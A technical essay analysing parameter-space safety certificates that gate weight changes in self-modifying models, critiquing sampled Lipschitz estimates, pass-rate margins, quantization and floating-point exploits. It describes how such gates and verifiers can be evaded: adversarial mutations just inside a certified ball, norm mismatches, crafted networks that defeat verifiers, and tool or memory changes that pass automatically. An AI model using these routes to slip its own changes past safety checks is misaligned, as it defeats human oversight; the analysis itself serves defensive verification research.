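# Adversarial mutation analysis for parameter-space safety certificates

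## Safety certificates for models whose weights change

A parameter-space safety certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model stays safe when its parameters change by a limited amount. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Adversarial mutation analysis studies the most harmful change within that limit. The certificate holds if the model stays safe under that change and is false otherwise, even if many other changes are harmless.

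Developers usually test one fixed version of a model for safety, but the weights then change when someone fine-tunes the model on new data, compresses it for cheaper hardware or merges it with another model. Each of these steps produces a different model, which the old test results don't cover. Repeating the full test after every change is cautious, but it can be slow and expensive. A certificate reduces this work because developers prove once that a whole neighbourhood of models is safe, then check only whether each new model lies inside it.

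AI systems have begun to make such changes themselves. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights and its graded answers. The model edited its weights without gradient training and became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had never seen. Smaller models from one family either made no edits or made edits that broke them. AI systems also train other models. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents trained a small base model for 104 hours, after which it matched the vendor's finished version on average.

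### The parts of a certificate

A model's d parameters form a vector θ. A mutation is any change Δ to θ, and it gives a new model θ + Δ. Mutations need not be random; a training step and a deliberate edit to a single weight both count.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, built a certificate for a small neural network (d = 240 parameters) that steers a simulated robot across a plane. The robot has to get from a start point to a target while avoiding three round obstacles. The oracle, Scrivens's term for the test that decides whether a model counts as safe, simulates the robot's journeys and fails any network that lets the robot's centre enter an obstacle. The operating domain, the set of scenarios on which the test runs, consists of 100 fixed pairs of start and target points.

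A certificate requires knowing how close the model came to failing, as well as whether it passed. This distance is the margin, m, in the units of whatever the test measures. For the robot, m is the smallest gap between its path and any obstacle, over all scenarios and moments. The best controller among 5,000 random candidates had a margin of 0.326.

The gate is the rule that accepts or rejects a proposed mutation. The gate that Scrivens proposes measures only how far the new parameter vector lies from the verified one, and accepts anything closer than a certified radius r, which came to 0.0073. The certified region, meaning the set of parameter vectors that the certificate declares safe, is therefore a ball around the verified model. This gate takes 0.01 milliseconds, whereas running the safety test on a mutation took 410 milliseconds in this experiment.

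The trust in that ball rests on a test in which Scrivens drew 200 random mutations from inside it and found them all safe. If the draws were independent, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of such draws are unsafe. This is weaker than a certificate, which claims that every mutation in the region is safe. The test is useful for predicting the safety of future random draws, but it is weak evidence about a mutation that someone, or some process, selects for its effect.

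The term "soundness" can hide this difference. The companion theory paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), defines a gate as sound if every model it accepts is safe, so a sound gate has no false acceptances (unsafe mutations that get through). In the experiments, however, Scrivens also uses "100% soundness" for the 200 passes out of 200, even though the definition covers infinitely many mutations.

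### Random, directed and adversarial mutations

A model with three weights is enough to show why the choice of mutation matters. Let the measured quantity be

f = w₁(w₂ − w₃),

and let the verified model have the weights (1, 3, 1). Then f = 1 × (3 − 1) = 2. Suppose the model counts as safe as long as f stays below 3, so its margin is 1. The size of a mutation, written ‖Δ‖, is its ordinary length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The mutations below all have a size of about 0.49.

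| Change to (w₁, w₂, w₃) | New value of f | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.35, 0.35) | 2.00 | safe, f unchanged |
| (0.49, 0, 0) | 2.98 | safe, barely |
| (0.4, 0.2, −0.2) | 3.36 | unsafe |

Raising w₂ and w₃ together has no effect because the two changes cancel. Raising w₁ alone uses nearly the whole margin. The last mutation has the same total size but changes all three weights, each in the direction that increases f, and the model fails.

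A random mutation is drawn from a fixed distribution, usually Gaussian noise, without regard to its effect. Scrivens used such noise both to test the ball and to generate proposals in the basic gate experiment. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, only about 19% of mutations left a safe controller safe. The gate experiment used a smaller standard deviation of 0.00033, which gives a typical mutation size of about 0.005, inside the certified radius. The gate accepted all 500 proposals, and none was unsafe.

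A directed mutation is a weight change chosen to improve an objective, as every ordinary training step is. Scrivens tested these too, following the gradient of the controller's performance until its weights had moved 95% of the way to the edge of their ball. Performance rose by about 3%, and all 200 steps were safe. For a gate that will face an optimiser, this is better evidence than a test with random noise. But the experiment optimised the controller's performance, and the direction that improves navigation need not be the one that brings the robot closest to an obstacle.

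An adversarial mutation is the allowed mutation that harms safety most. In the three-weight example, it is the Δ within the permitted size that makes f largest. The definition depends only on the mutation's effect, so it doesn't require a malicious agent. Considering the worst mutation reduces a claim about infinitely many mutations to a claim about one, because if the worst mutation in a region is safe, all the others in that region are too.

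Ordinary training can produce harmful mutations. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten AI agents to train the strongest assistant they could from the same base model, with no mention of safety in the instructions. In a second stage, each agent received votes from people who had compared its model's answers with those of other models, then trained its model further. During this stage, one model's human rating rose relative to a fixed reference model, but so did its score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, from 2.6 to 24.5. Three other models became safer by that measure. These were large training runs with no certified radius, so they do not refute any certificate, but they show that optimisation can produce a harmful change even when harm is not the objective.

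In the more familiar case, an attacker who can write to the weights or controls part of the training data may search for a change that passes the gate but breaks the model.

A routine conversion changes the weights without any search. Suppose an engineer stores the robot's 240 weights to three decimal places. Rounding moves each weight by at most 0.0005, so the whole vector moves by at most 0.0005 × √240, or about 0.0077, which is slightly more than the certified radius of 0.0073. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, a typical conversion moves the vector by only about 0.0045, which is within the radius. The engineer does not choose the direction of the change, but an unlucky combination of roundings could still move the weights in a harmful direction.

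### Changed weights and changed inputs

In machine learning, "adversarial" more often describes inputs, such as an image with a few altered pixels that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Verification tools such as Reluplex and α-β-CROWN address that problem by checking whether a fixed network behaves properly on every input within some distance of a given one. Scrivens contrasts this with the parameter-space question of whether all nearby networks are safe on a fixed set of scenarios.

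Neither guarantee can replace the other. A certificate for the robot's weights covers only the 100 start and target pairs in its operating domain, even if the weights never change. A certificate for inputs applies to one particular network and no longer holds once the weights change. An adversary who alters an input affects the model's response to that input, while one who alters a weight can affect its response to every input.

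### The ball rule and its proof

The certified radius comes from two numbers. One is the margin m. The other is a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that a mutation of size s changes the measured quantity by at most L times s. The gate then accepts a mutation if

‖Δ‖ < r, where r = m/L.

The ball is larger when the model's margin is wide and smaller when its behaviour changes sharply with its weights. For the robot, m = 0.326 and L = 44.57 give a radius of 0.0073.

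Scrivens proves the rule with the triangle inequality, and the argument takes two lines:

1. If ‖Δ‖ < m/L, the measured quantity changes by at most L‖Δ‖, which is less than L × (m/L) = m.
2. The verified model could absorb any change smaller than m without failing, so the mutated model is safe.

Every point on the robot's path therefore shifts by less than the smallest gap between the original path and the obstacles, so the new path cannot touch an obstacle.

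The proof does not depend on where Δ came from. It applies equally to noise, a training step and a change made by an attacker with full knowledge of the network, so in that sense the ball rule already covers adversarial mutations. However, the first line assumes that L bounds the effect of every mutation in the ball, including adversarial ones, so choosing L still requires reasoning about the worst case.

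In the three-weight model, setting L too low leads to a false acceptance. Suppose an engineer estimates L by changing one weight at a time. Changing w₁ moves f by exactly 2 per unit, and changing w₂ or w₃ moves it by 1 per unit. The engineer takes the largest of these, L = 2, and obtains r = 1/2 = 0.5. The gate now accepts the mutation (0.4, 0.2, −0.2), whose size is 0.49, although it raises f to 3.36. The two-line proof is still valid, but its premise that L is a Lipschitz constant for this ball is false, because the mutation changed f by 1.36 over a distance of 0.49, or nearly 2.8 per unit.

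The figure of 44.57 for the robot is also a sampled estimate. Scrivens took the largest effect per unit of size among 300 trial mutations and multiplied it by 2.5. The same factor would cut the three-weight model's radius to 0.2, within which every mutation is safe. But the factor is a precaution, with no proof that it is large enough.

In one of the later experiments, the estimated Lipschitz constant may have been too small. Scrivens added obstacles to the workspace of a simulated robot arm and let an optimiser improve the controller through a series of balls, again with estimated constants. Four of five runs had no false acceptances, but the fifth had six in 400 checks. A true Lipschitz constant, together with a margin measured on the same scenarios, would have ruled out false acceptances, so at least one of those conditions failed.

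### Where the question comes from

Scrivens's case for such certificates starts from an objection to a more obvious gate, a classifier that learns to label mutations as safe or unsafe. If a system modifies itself indefinitely, its gate should satisfy two conditions. The false acceptance rates at each step should add up to a finite total, which leaves a positive chance that no unsafe mutation ever gets through. The acceptance rates for safe mutations should add up to infinity, or else the system eventually stops improving.

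It is hard for a classifier to meet both conditions because safe and unsafe mutations look alike in the features it uses. If δ is the share of unsafe mutations it accepts, then the share of safe mutations it accepts is at most C × δ^β, where C depends on how much the two groups overlap and β is less than 1. Pushing δ towards zero therefore pushes the share of safe mutations accepted towards zero too. Scrivens proves that the two conditions are incompatible when δ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p > 1, where n is the step number. The theorem does not rule out some schedules in which δ falls more slowly. On the robot, Scrivens found both kinds of failure. A classifier trained once accepted 37% of unsafe mutations on average, while one retrained regularly rejected every mutation after step 42.

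A sound gate avoids the trade-off, since its false acceptance rate is zero by construction. But Scrivens compares the two kinds of gate on mutations from the same distribution, and an adversary has no reason to stay within it. Outside that distribution, a classifier's average error rate offers no protection, while a valid certificate would still hold. Certificates should have their greatest advantage in this setting, but the experiments don't test it. The eighth of the nine limitations that Scrivens lists reads in full, "No adversarial mutation analysis."

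How serious the omission is depends on the source of L. For networks of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also derives bounds on L mathematically. If those derivations are right, the proof already covers the adversarial mutation, and a search for it could only expose an error in the mathematics or the code. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, L is an estimate, so Scrivens describes the absence of false acceptances as conditional. Scrivens defends this conditional guarantee as a falsifiable engineering claim that better estimates of L can strengthen. An adversarial search would test the claim directly, because a single unsafe mutation inside the certified radius would falsify it.

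## Write down exactly what the certificate claims

An unsafe mutation can refute a certificate only if the developers stated the claim precisely enough for everyone to agree that the mutation counts. If the claim is just "The model is safe within a radius of 0.0073," an engineer could object that the mutation changed weights nobody meant to include, that the failure happened on a journey outside the test, or that it appears only on a different chip.

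A complete claim fills in six blanks. The right-hand column gives the answers for the robot controller that Scrivens tested.

| Blank | Robot controller |
|---|---|
| Which weights may change | All 240 |
| By how much, and in which norm | Less than 0.0073 in Euclidean length |
| Who chooses the change, and with what knowledge | A random number generator, with none |
| Operating domain | 100 fixed pairs of start and target points |
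| Safety test | The robot's centre never enters an obstacle |
| Running system | One simulator, which advances in steps of 0.02 seconds |

**Weights.** The radius depends on which weights may change. Twelve of the 240 are time constants, which set how quickly each unit of the network responds. If only those may change, Scrivens estimates a radius 37 times larger than for the whole network. But this larger radius covers no change to the other 228 weights, however small.

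A **norm** measures the size of a change. Euclidean length combines the changes to all the weights, while the maximum norm is the largest change to any one weight. If an attacker may change each of the 240 weights by up to 0.001, the combined Euclidean length can reach 0.001 × √240, or about 0.0155, which is more than twice the certified radius of 0.0073. The ball covers this kind of attacker only up to 0.0073/√240, or about 0.00047 per weight. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar general result for changed inputs, showing that an attacker who uses a different norm from the certificate's may find harmful changes at sizes that look safe.

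**Who chooses the mutation and what they know.** An attacker may know the weights, the safety test and the certificate itself. If the radius depends on an estimate, an attacker who knows the radius can search for unsafe mutations just inside the ball, where the gate will accept any mutation.

**Operating domain.** Scrivens defends a fixed domain by noting that safety standards for aircraft and cars work the same way, and that a classifier's accuracy also holds only for data like its training data. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a certificate to cover everything. Still, a list of 100 journeys is a narrow domain that excludes a journey starting slightly to the left of a listed one. A domain covering every start point in an area would be more useful, but harder to prove anything about.

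**Safety test.** "Safe" can have an unexpected meaning. In the first experiments with a simulated robot arm, Scrivens counted a controller as safe if its average reward was at least −20. "No unsafe mutations" there means that none had an average reward below −20, not that none hit an obstacle.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

Here are two ways to fill in the blanks for the robot.

> **Weak claim.** Suppose we draw a random change to the 240 weights the same way as in the test of the ball with radius 0.0073. With 95% confidence, there is a less than 1.5% chance that the changed controller steers the robot's centre into an obstacle on any of the 100 listed journeys in the simulator.

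> The **strong claim** is that the controller keeps the robot's centre out of every obstacle on all 100 listed journeys after any change to its 240 weights with a Euclidean length below 0.0073. This includes changes chosen by anyone with full knowledge of the weights, the test and this certificate. The claim applies to the same simulator, with the same number format and order of operations.

The strong claim implies that noise inside the ball is harmless, but the weak claim implies very little about changes that someone selects. If the true share of unsafe draws is 1.5%, someone who draws 200 mutations and keeps the most harmful one will get an unsafe mutation about 95% of the time. This attacker only has to be able to run the safety test and doesn't need to understand the network.

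A single unsafe mutation inside the ball refutes the strong claim, whereas the weak claim holds as long as such mutations are rare. The robot experiment supports the weak claim. The strong claim needs a proven Lipschitz constant, which can make the radius much smaller. For another controller with 240 weights, Scrivens obtained a radius of 0.0262 from an estimated constant and only 0.0021 from a mathematically derived one. A developer who worries only about random hardware noise might reasonably prefer the weak claim and the larger radius. If an optimiser or an attacker will choose the weights, the weak claim is not enough, because the chosen weights could be among the rare unsafe ones.

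### The same gate with 10 prompts and with 50

Scrivens's largest experiment shows how much depends on the safety test. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The added matrices had 1,261,568 parameters, less than 0.02% of the model's total, and the ball covered changes only to those parameters.

Training ran for 200 steps. The gate accepted a step without testing if it stayed within 0.011 of the current checkpoint. Otherwise, the safety test ran on the new model, which could then become the centre of the next ball. The test used 10 adversarial prompts (requests designed to draw out harmful answers) in one run and 50 prompts from five categories of attack in another.

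| | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the ball accepted | 158 of 200 (79%) | 151 of 200 (75.5%) |
| Checkpoints tested | 42 | 49 |
| Checkpoints the test rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Final model's pass rate | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Final model safe? | Yes | No |

Scrivens reports a false acceptance rate of zero, but this is a prediction from the theory. Neither run measured it, because the safety test never ran on the mutations that the ball accepted. In both runs, the accepted steps and the tested checkpoints add up to 200. Scrivens also reports that the ball saved 7,550 prompt evaluations in the longer test, which is exactly 151 × 50.

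The unsafe final model is a more direct problem, and it could have come about in several ways. The ball may have accepted an unsafe step from a safe checkpoint, which would be a false acceptance. The run may have continued from a checkpoint that the test had rejected. The original model may already have failed one of the 50 prompts, in which case there was no safe model to draw a ball around. Or, if the model's answers vary between attempts, the same weights could have passed once and failed later. The reported totals don't show which of these happened, but any of them would contradict a guarantee that the gate lets only safe models through.

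Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rates, 79% and 75.5%, as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety test. This is weak evidence, because a stricter test should usually leave a model closer to failing, which should shrink the ball and make it accept fewer steps. The similar rates suggest that the radius did not respond to the harder test, although the comparison is rough because the two runs followed different training paths.

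### Why a pass rate has no useful Lipschitz constant

Scrivens gets the radius of 0.011 by dividing 1.0, the model's pass rate, by 90.59, the sum of the estimated Lipschitz constants. This treats the pass rate as the margin, but a margin is the distance to failure. In the 50-prompt run, a score of 0.98 already counted as unsafe, so a model that passes every prompt has a margin of only 0.02. Dividing that by 90.59 gives a radius of about 0.0002, which is 50 times smaller.

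Even the smaller radius would be unproven, because a pass rate changes in jumps. With 50 prompts, it can only be 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1. Somewhere on the straight line between a model that scores 1 and a model that scores 0.98, the score jumps by at least 0.02, and two models on either side of that jump can be arbitrarily close together. The score changes by at least 20 per unit of distance if they are 0.001 apart, and by at least 20,000 if they are a millionth apart, so no fixed L is large enough.

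The exception is a region where the pass rate never changes. L = 0 would work there, but the certificate was supposed to establish that such a region exists. Trial mutations can hide this difficulty. Most small ones change no answers, which suggests that L is zero, while the few that flip an answer give an estimate of L that depends on the size of the mutation.

A better approach is to measure a continuous quantity that determines each pass or fail. If a prompt has one acceptable reply and one harmful reply, developers could subtract the harmful reply's log-probability from the acceptable reply's. The model passes as long as this gap is positive for every prompt, and the smallest gap plays the same role as the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle. Free-form answers are harder to measure this way because there are many ways to write a harmful reply.

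In an experiment with the older language model GPT-2, Scrivens did use a continuous quantity, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The model had a perplexity of 16.3, and the experiment counted it as safe if its perplexity stayed below 32.6. This solves the mathematical problem, since a Lipschitz constant can exist for perplexity, but it doesn't certify safety in the usual sense, because a model that predicts text well can still give harmful answers.

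### Converting the weights after certification

Developers often certify a model in one number format and run it in another. This conversion is a mutation, like the rounding of the robot's weights, so the converted weights have to lie inside the ball.

The largest controller for which Scrivens derived a radius mathematically has d = 17,408 weights and r = 0.00003. Suppose an engineer rounds every weight to the nearest point on a grid with step s.

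1. Rounding moves each weight by at most s/2.
2. In the worst case, every weight moves that far, and the whole vector moves by (s/2) × √17,408, or about 66s.
3. The vector is sure to stay inside the ball only if 66s is less than 0.00003, so s must be below about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Ordinary 32-bit numbers meet this condition for weights between −1 and 1, where they are at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Half precision, the common 16-bit format, does not meet it. For weights between 1/16 and 1/8, its values are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart, which is more than 130 times too coarse. If the rounding errors spread evenly, even a typical conversion of such weights would move the vector by about 0.0023, or 77 times the radius.

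If the converted model falls outside the ball, the certificate no longer covers it. The model may still be safe, but the engineer needs to test it or certify it again. A conversion that stays inside the ball still leaves less room for later changes. If rounding may move the weights by a, those changes must be shorter than r − a.

The Qwen experiment contains a less obvious case. Scrivens stored the frozen weights in a 4-bit format during training. If an engineer later attached the trained matrices to the full-precision model, the frozen weights would change, and the claim allows no change to them.

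*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) shows that someone can prepare a model so that compression changes its behaviour. If a model comes from an untrusted source, a good test result before compression is therefore weak evidence about the compressed model. It is safest to compress the model first, then test and certify the version that will run.

Scrivens leaves quantized weights (weights restricted to a grid) to future work. That limitation concerns the theorem about classifiers. The proof of the ball rule uses only distance, so it applies to any rounded weight vector inside the ball.

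### Exact arithmetic and real computers

A proof usually assumes the network computes with exact numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, because the 32-bit format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. The result can also change with the order of operations, which may depend on the chip, the software library or the number of inputs in a batch.

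Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these differences can break a certificate. They studied certificates for inputs, using a verifier that either proves no small change to an image alters its label or finds one that does. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched for tiny changes that altered the label on a real system. They tested 64 images on five implementations of the network's arithmetic, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a label-changing image that the verifier had ruled out. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

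Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further by building networks whose behaviour depended on the system running them. One read handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy when a GPU processed ten images at a time, and 0.11% when the same GPU processed one at a time. None of the eight verifiers they tested caught every such network. Rounding has much smaller effects in most ordinary networks, but a certificate meant to hold against attackers has to allow for deliberately constructed networks like these.

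A weight certificate can allow for rounding by reserving part of the margin. If rounding on the named system can change the measured quantity by at most e, the radius becomes (m − e)/L. This works only if e is a proven bound that also covers the original margin measurement. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing an allowance, such as certifying a limit of 0.1 and then claiming 0.09999. They recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. Szász and colleagues expect practical guarantees to need strong assumptions about the running system, such as a fixed order of operations.

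### Changes that a weight certificate leaves out

Developers may add a separate certificate for inputs outside the operating domain, but the two certificates together leave a gap. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by a single weight w and is safe if the result is below 1.25. At x = 1 and w = 1, the result is 1.

- If only the weight changes, by up to 0.2, the result is at most 1.2, which is safe.
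- If only the input changes, by up to 0.2, the result is again at most 1.2.
- If both change by 0.2, the result is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, which is unsafe.

The two separate certificates are correct, but an attacker who controls both the input and the weight can still cause a failure. A claim of safety against such an attacker needs a single proof in which both vary together.

Jia and Rinard studied a related case in which the attacker supplies the network as well as its inputs, as could happen if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from someone else. They built a network that a second verifier, CROWN, certified as robust, and then found inputs that broke the guarantee on all five implementations. CROWN had resisted their earlier attack on ordinary networks, so controlling the weights helped the attacker.

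Many AI systems also include code, tools and stored memory. A system might gain access to a payment tool, rewrite the program that calls the model or save new instructions for itself without changing the weights. The mutation Δ is then zero, which lies inside every ball, so the gate would accept these changes automatically. Developers therefore need to hold everything outside the weights fixed or check it in some other way.

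### Distance is an imperfect measure of change

Two weight vectors can be far apart and still give a network the same behaviour. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) illustrates this with networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

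A network with one such unit and two weights outputs w₂ × ReLU(w₁x). The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give the same output for every x, although they are about 99 apart. A ball around the first network would exclude the second, so the gate would reject a harmless change. This makes the gate less useful but still sound.

The rescaling also affects how large a certified ball can be. Suppose the input is 1 and the model becomes unsafe if its output falls to 0.5. Starting from (1, 1), the nearest unsafe weights are about 0.41 away. Starting from (100, 0.01), lowering the second weight by 0.005 is enough to make the model unsafe. The two networks behave identically, but their largest possible certified radii differ by a factor of about 80, so a larger radius does not prove that one model is more robust than another.

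Rescaling can also change how a network responds to further training. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that a rescaled network gives the same outputs at first, but its gradients can become so large that more training pushes it into different behaviour. A system that repeatedly modifies itself could therefore make a harmless change that leaves it more sensitive to the next one.

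The exact cancellation depends on the type of unit. *Flat oceans* (2026) applied the same rescaling to networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and their outputs did change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) surveys the wider family of weight changes that preserve behaviour. Developers could avoid the problem by measuring changes in outputs instead of weights, but running the model on every proposal would make the gate much slower.

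### Certified robustness and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They criticize certificates for inputs, mainly because a stable prediction may still be wrong. An attacker may have altered the input before the model saw it, and the altered input can also receive a certificate. In an extreme case, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, so it receives a certificate for every input.

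This objection applies somewhat differently to weights. A developer runs the safety test on the central model before certifying anything, which gives at least some evidence that the model is sound. The weakness is instead in the test, because the certificate can be valid even if every model in the ball shares a flaw that the test misses. For example, a test that every model passes would let a developer certify any set of weights.

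Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other protections, and that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where not to search. They call the possible result security theatre. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think the false confidence could outweigh the benefit. How serious this is depends on what users are told. A statement with all six blanks filled in is much harder to mistake for a general promise of safety than the words "certified safe".

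A valid certificate rules out every attack within its limits, including new ones, which tend to defeat defences built against known attacks. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless argue that only the absence of a certificate is currently reliable enough to act on. A weight gate can act on that absence by sending every mutation outside the ball to the full safety test.

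## Why random probes miss the worst direction

The strong claim requires a Lipschitz constant that holds in every direction, but sampled estimates come mostly from random directions. In a model with many weights, almost every random direction is far less harmful than the worst one.

The three-weight model f = w₁(w₂ − w₃) rises fastest in the direction of its gradient, (2, 1, −1), which lists the rate at which f changes with each weight. The unsafe mutation (0.4, 0.2, −0.2) points in the same direction. A random direction is often fairly close to the gradient when a model has three weights, but almost never when it has thousands.

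### One sensitive direction among many

When safety depends on a single number, only the part of a small mutation that lies along the gradient changes that number. A random mutation spreads its length over d perpendicular directions, where d is the number of weights, and only one of these is the gradient direction. The part along the gradient therefore shrinks as d grows.

Let G be the length of the gradient.

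1. Take a random direction of length 1 and split it into d perpendicular components, one of them along the gradient. The squares of the components add up to 1.
2. No direction is favoured, so each square averages 1/d. The component along the gradient is therefore typically about 1/√d.
3. A mutation of size s in this direction changes the measured quantity by about sG/√d. A mutation of the same size along the gradient changes it by sG.

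The worst direction is therefore √d times as harmful as a typical one. This factor is about 15 for the robot's 240 weights and 384 for the 147,456 adapter weights in the GPT-2 experiment.

Some measured quantities have several parts, such as the two coordinates of the robot's position. Each part has its own sensitive direction, so a random mutation has more chances to hit one, and the gap narrows. The Jacobian J is the table of rates at which each part changes with each weight. A typical random direction of length 1 changes the whole quantity by ‖J‖_F/√d, where the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The worst direction changes it by σ_max, the largest singular value of J. The ratio of typical to worst is therefore

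‖J‖_F / (√d × σ_max).

For the robot's position at one moment, this ratio is at most √(2/240), so the worst direction is at least 11 times as harmful as a typical one. For its paths over all 100 journeys, J has thousands of rows, so the ratio could come close to 1 if very many directions mattered equally, or stay near 1/√240 if one dominated.

Researchers have calculated this gap for changes to inputs, where the geometry is the same. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) examined a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs. With a 1% failure rate allowed, the classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change. This ratio is less than √2,500 = 50 because limiting failures to 1% requires smaller noise than a typical draw would allow.

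Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √d relationship for linear classifiers and for others with nearly flat decision boundaries. They also studied an attacker who searches for the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The smallest harmful change this attacker can find is about √(d/m) times the true minimum. For the GPT-2 adapters, an optimiser confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions could do harm with a mutation about 10 times the minimum size, while a random direction would typically need one 384 times the minimum.

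### How far off a sampled estimate can be

Scrivens's procedure keeps the largest effect among many probes and multiplies it by a safety factor. Both steps help, and we can calculate by how much for a linear function. Its true Lipschitz constant is G, and each probe's effect is approximately G/√d times a standard normal variable. The table applies this approximation to the dimensions, random probe counts and safety factors from two of Scrivens's experiments.

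| | Robot's dimensions | GPT-2's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, d | 240 | 147,456 |
| √d | 15.5 | 384 |
| Random probes | 250 | 100 |
| Largest probe, in units of G/√d | 3.04 | 2.75 |
| Largest probe, as a share of G | 0.196 | 0.0072 |
| Safety factor | 2.5 | 5 |
| Estimated L, as a share of G | 0.49 | 0.036 |
| Estimate is too small by a factor of | 2 | 28 |

The estimate with the larger safety factor also has the larger error, because doubling the factor does little when √d is 25 times as large. Extra probes help even less. With 10,000 probes instead of 100, the GPT-2 estimate would still be about 19 times too small. To reach the true constant with a safety factor of 5, a probe's component along the gradient would have to be at least a fifth of the probe's length, which would take more than 10^1,300 random draws on average.

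Real networks are not linear, so the error can be larger or smaller than in the linear case. A gradient concentrated in a few weights is easier to find by changing one weight at a time, which is presumably why Scrivens added 50 such probes for the robot. But those probes covered at most 50 of the 240 weights. If the gradient is spread evenly across the weights, each single-weight probe has an effect of only G/√240, no better than a typical random probe.

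Curvature can make the gap much wider. Near a minimum of the measured quantity, the gradient almost vanishes and the second derivatives determine the damage. The damage from a random mutation then depends on the average curvature over all d directions, while the damage from the worst mutation depends on the largest. If one direction has nearly all the curvature, the worst mutation is about d times as harmful as a typical one, instead of √d times. The gradient may also grow towards the edge of the ball, so even an exact value of G at the centre may not be a Lipschitz constant for the whole ball.

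### Choosing the safety factor by calculation

Numerical analysts also estimate gradients from random probes, but they correct for the dimension. *Structured condition numbers and small sample condition estimation* (2016) describes the standard method. The average size of a random probe's effect is G times the Wallis factor, which is close to √(2/(π(d − ½))). Dividing by that factor therefore recovers G on average. This multiplies the average effect by about 19 for 240 weights and about 481 for 147,456.

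Very few probes are then enough for a rough estimate. With three, the estimate is within a factor of 10 of the true gradient length with probability 0.9989, according to *Condition numbers for the truncated total least squares problem and their estimations* (2020). *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (2025) uses the same correction for an epidemic model whose gradient is hard to calculate directly. For perplexity, backpropagation gives the exact gradient at the central model in one pass, so developers have little reason to estimate it from random probes.

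An average can still fall below the true value. For linear maps, *Randomized Local Model Order Reduction* (2017) uses random probes to construct an estimate that is an upper bound with a stated probability. Similar reasoning gives safety factors for the linear function in the table. To be 95% sure of reaching G, an engineer would have to multiply the largest probe by about 6.2 for the robot and 176 for GPT-2, whereas Scrivens used factors of 2.5 and 5.

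These factors depend on linearity. Without that or a similar assumption, sampling can't provide an upper bound, because the slope may be steeper where nobody sampled. Each observed slope shows only that the constant is at least that large. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point and constructs a lower confidence limit. Lowering the required confidence makes this limit more likely to exceed the true constant, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

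Other estimators have guarantees for large samples, but these weaken rapidly as the number of dimensions grows. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that an estimate from n uniform samples misses the Lipschitz constant by more than δ. The bound is 3 exp(−nκδ^(2q−1)), where q is the number of dimensions and κ depends on q. For q = 240 and δ = 0.5, the power of δ is about 10⁻¹⁴⁴, so unless κ is enormous, no practical number of samples makes the bound useful.

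### The test on the robot controller

Scrivens drew the robot's 250 random probes at five sizes. The largest effect among all 300 probes was about 17.8 per unit, which led to L = 44.57 and the radius of 0.0073. All 200 random mutations within that radius were safe.

For a linear function, 200 successes would be almost certain even if the ball's radius were twice what it should be. The worst mutation would use up the margin at about half that radius. But a random mutation at the edge of the ball would be unsafe only if nearly half its length lay along the harmful direction, which has a chance of less than one in a trillion. An engineer should therefore expect 200 successes whether or not the worst direction is safe.

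Scrivens's own check of the safety factor also suggests that random probes miss the worst direction. Scrivens repeated the test with factors from 1.0 to 4.0, and every random mutation was safe at every factor. With a factor of 1.0, which adds no allowance, the linear calculation makes the ball about five times too large, yet 200 random draws would still all be safe about 80% of the time. Scrivens recommends a factor above 2.0, but the test gives no reason to prefer one factor over another because it succeeded at all of them.

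The companion theory paper reports another 240-weight controller, for which Scrivens estimated L = 13.75 and obtained a radius of 0.0208, nearly three times as large. Again, all 200 mutations were safe. The controllers may differ in sensitivity, so the two radii don't contradict each other, but the random test would probably have given the same result if one of the estimates had been badly wrong.

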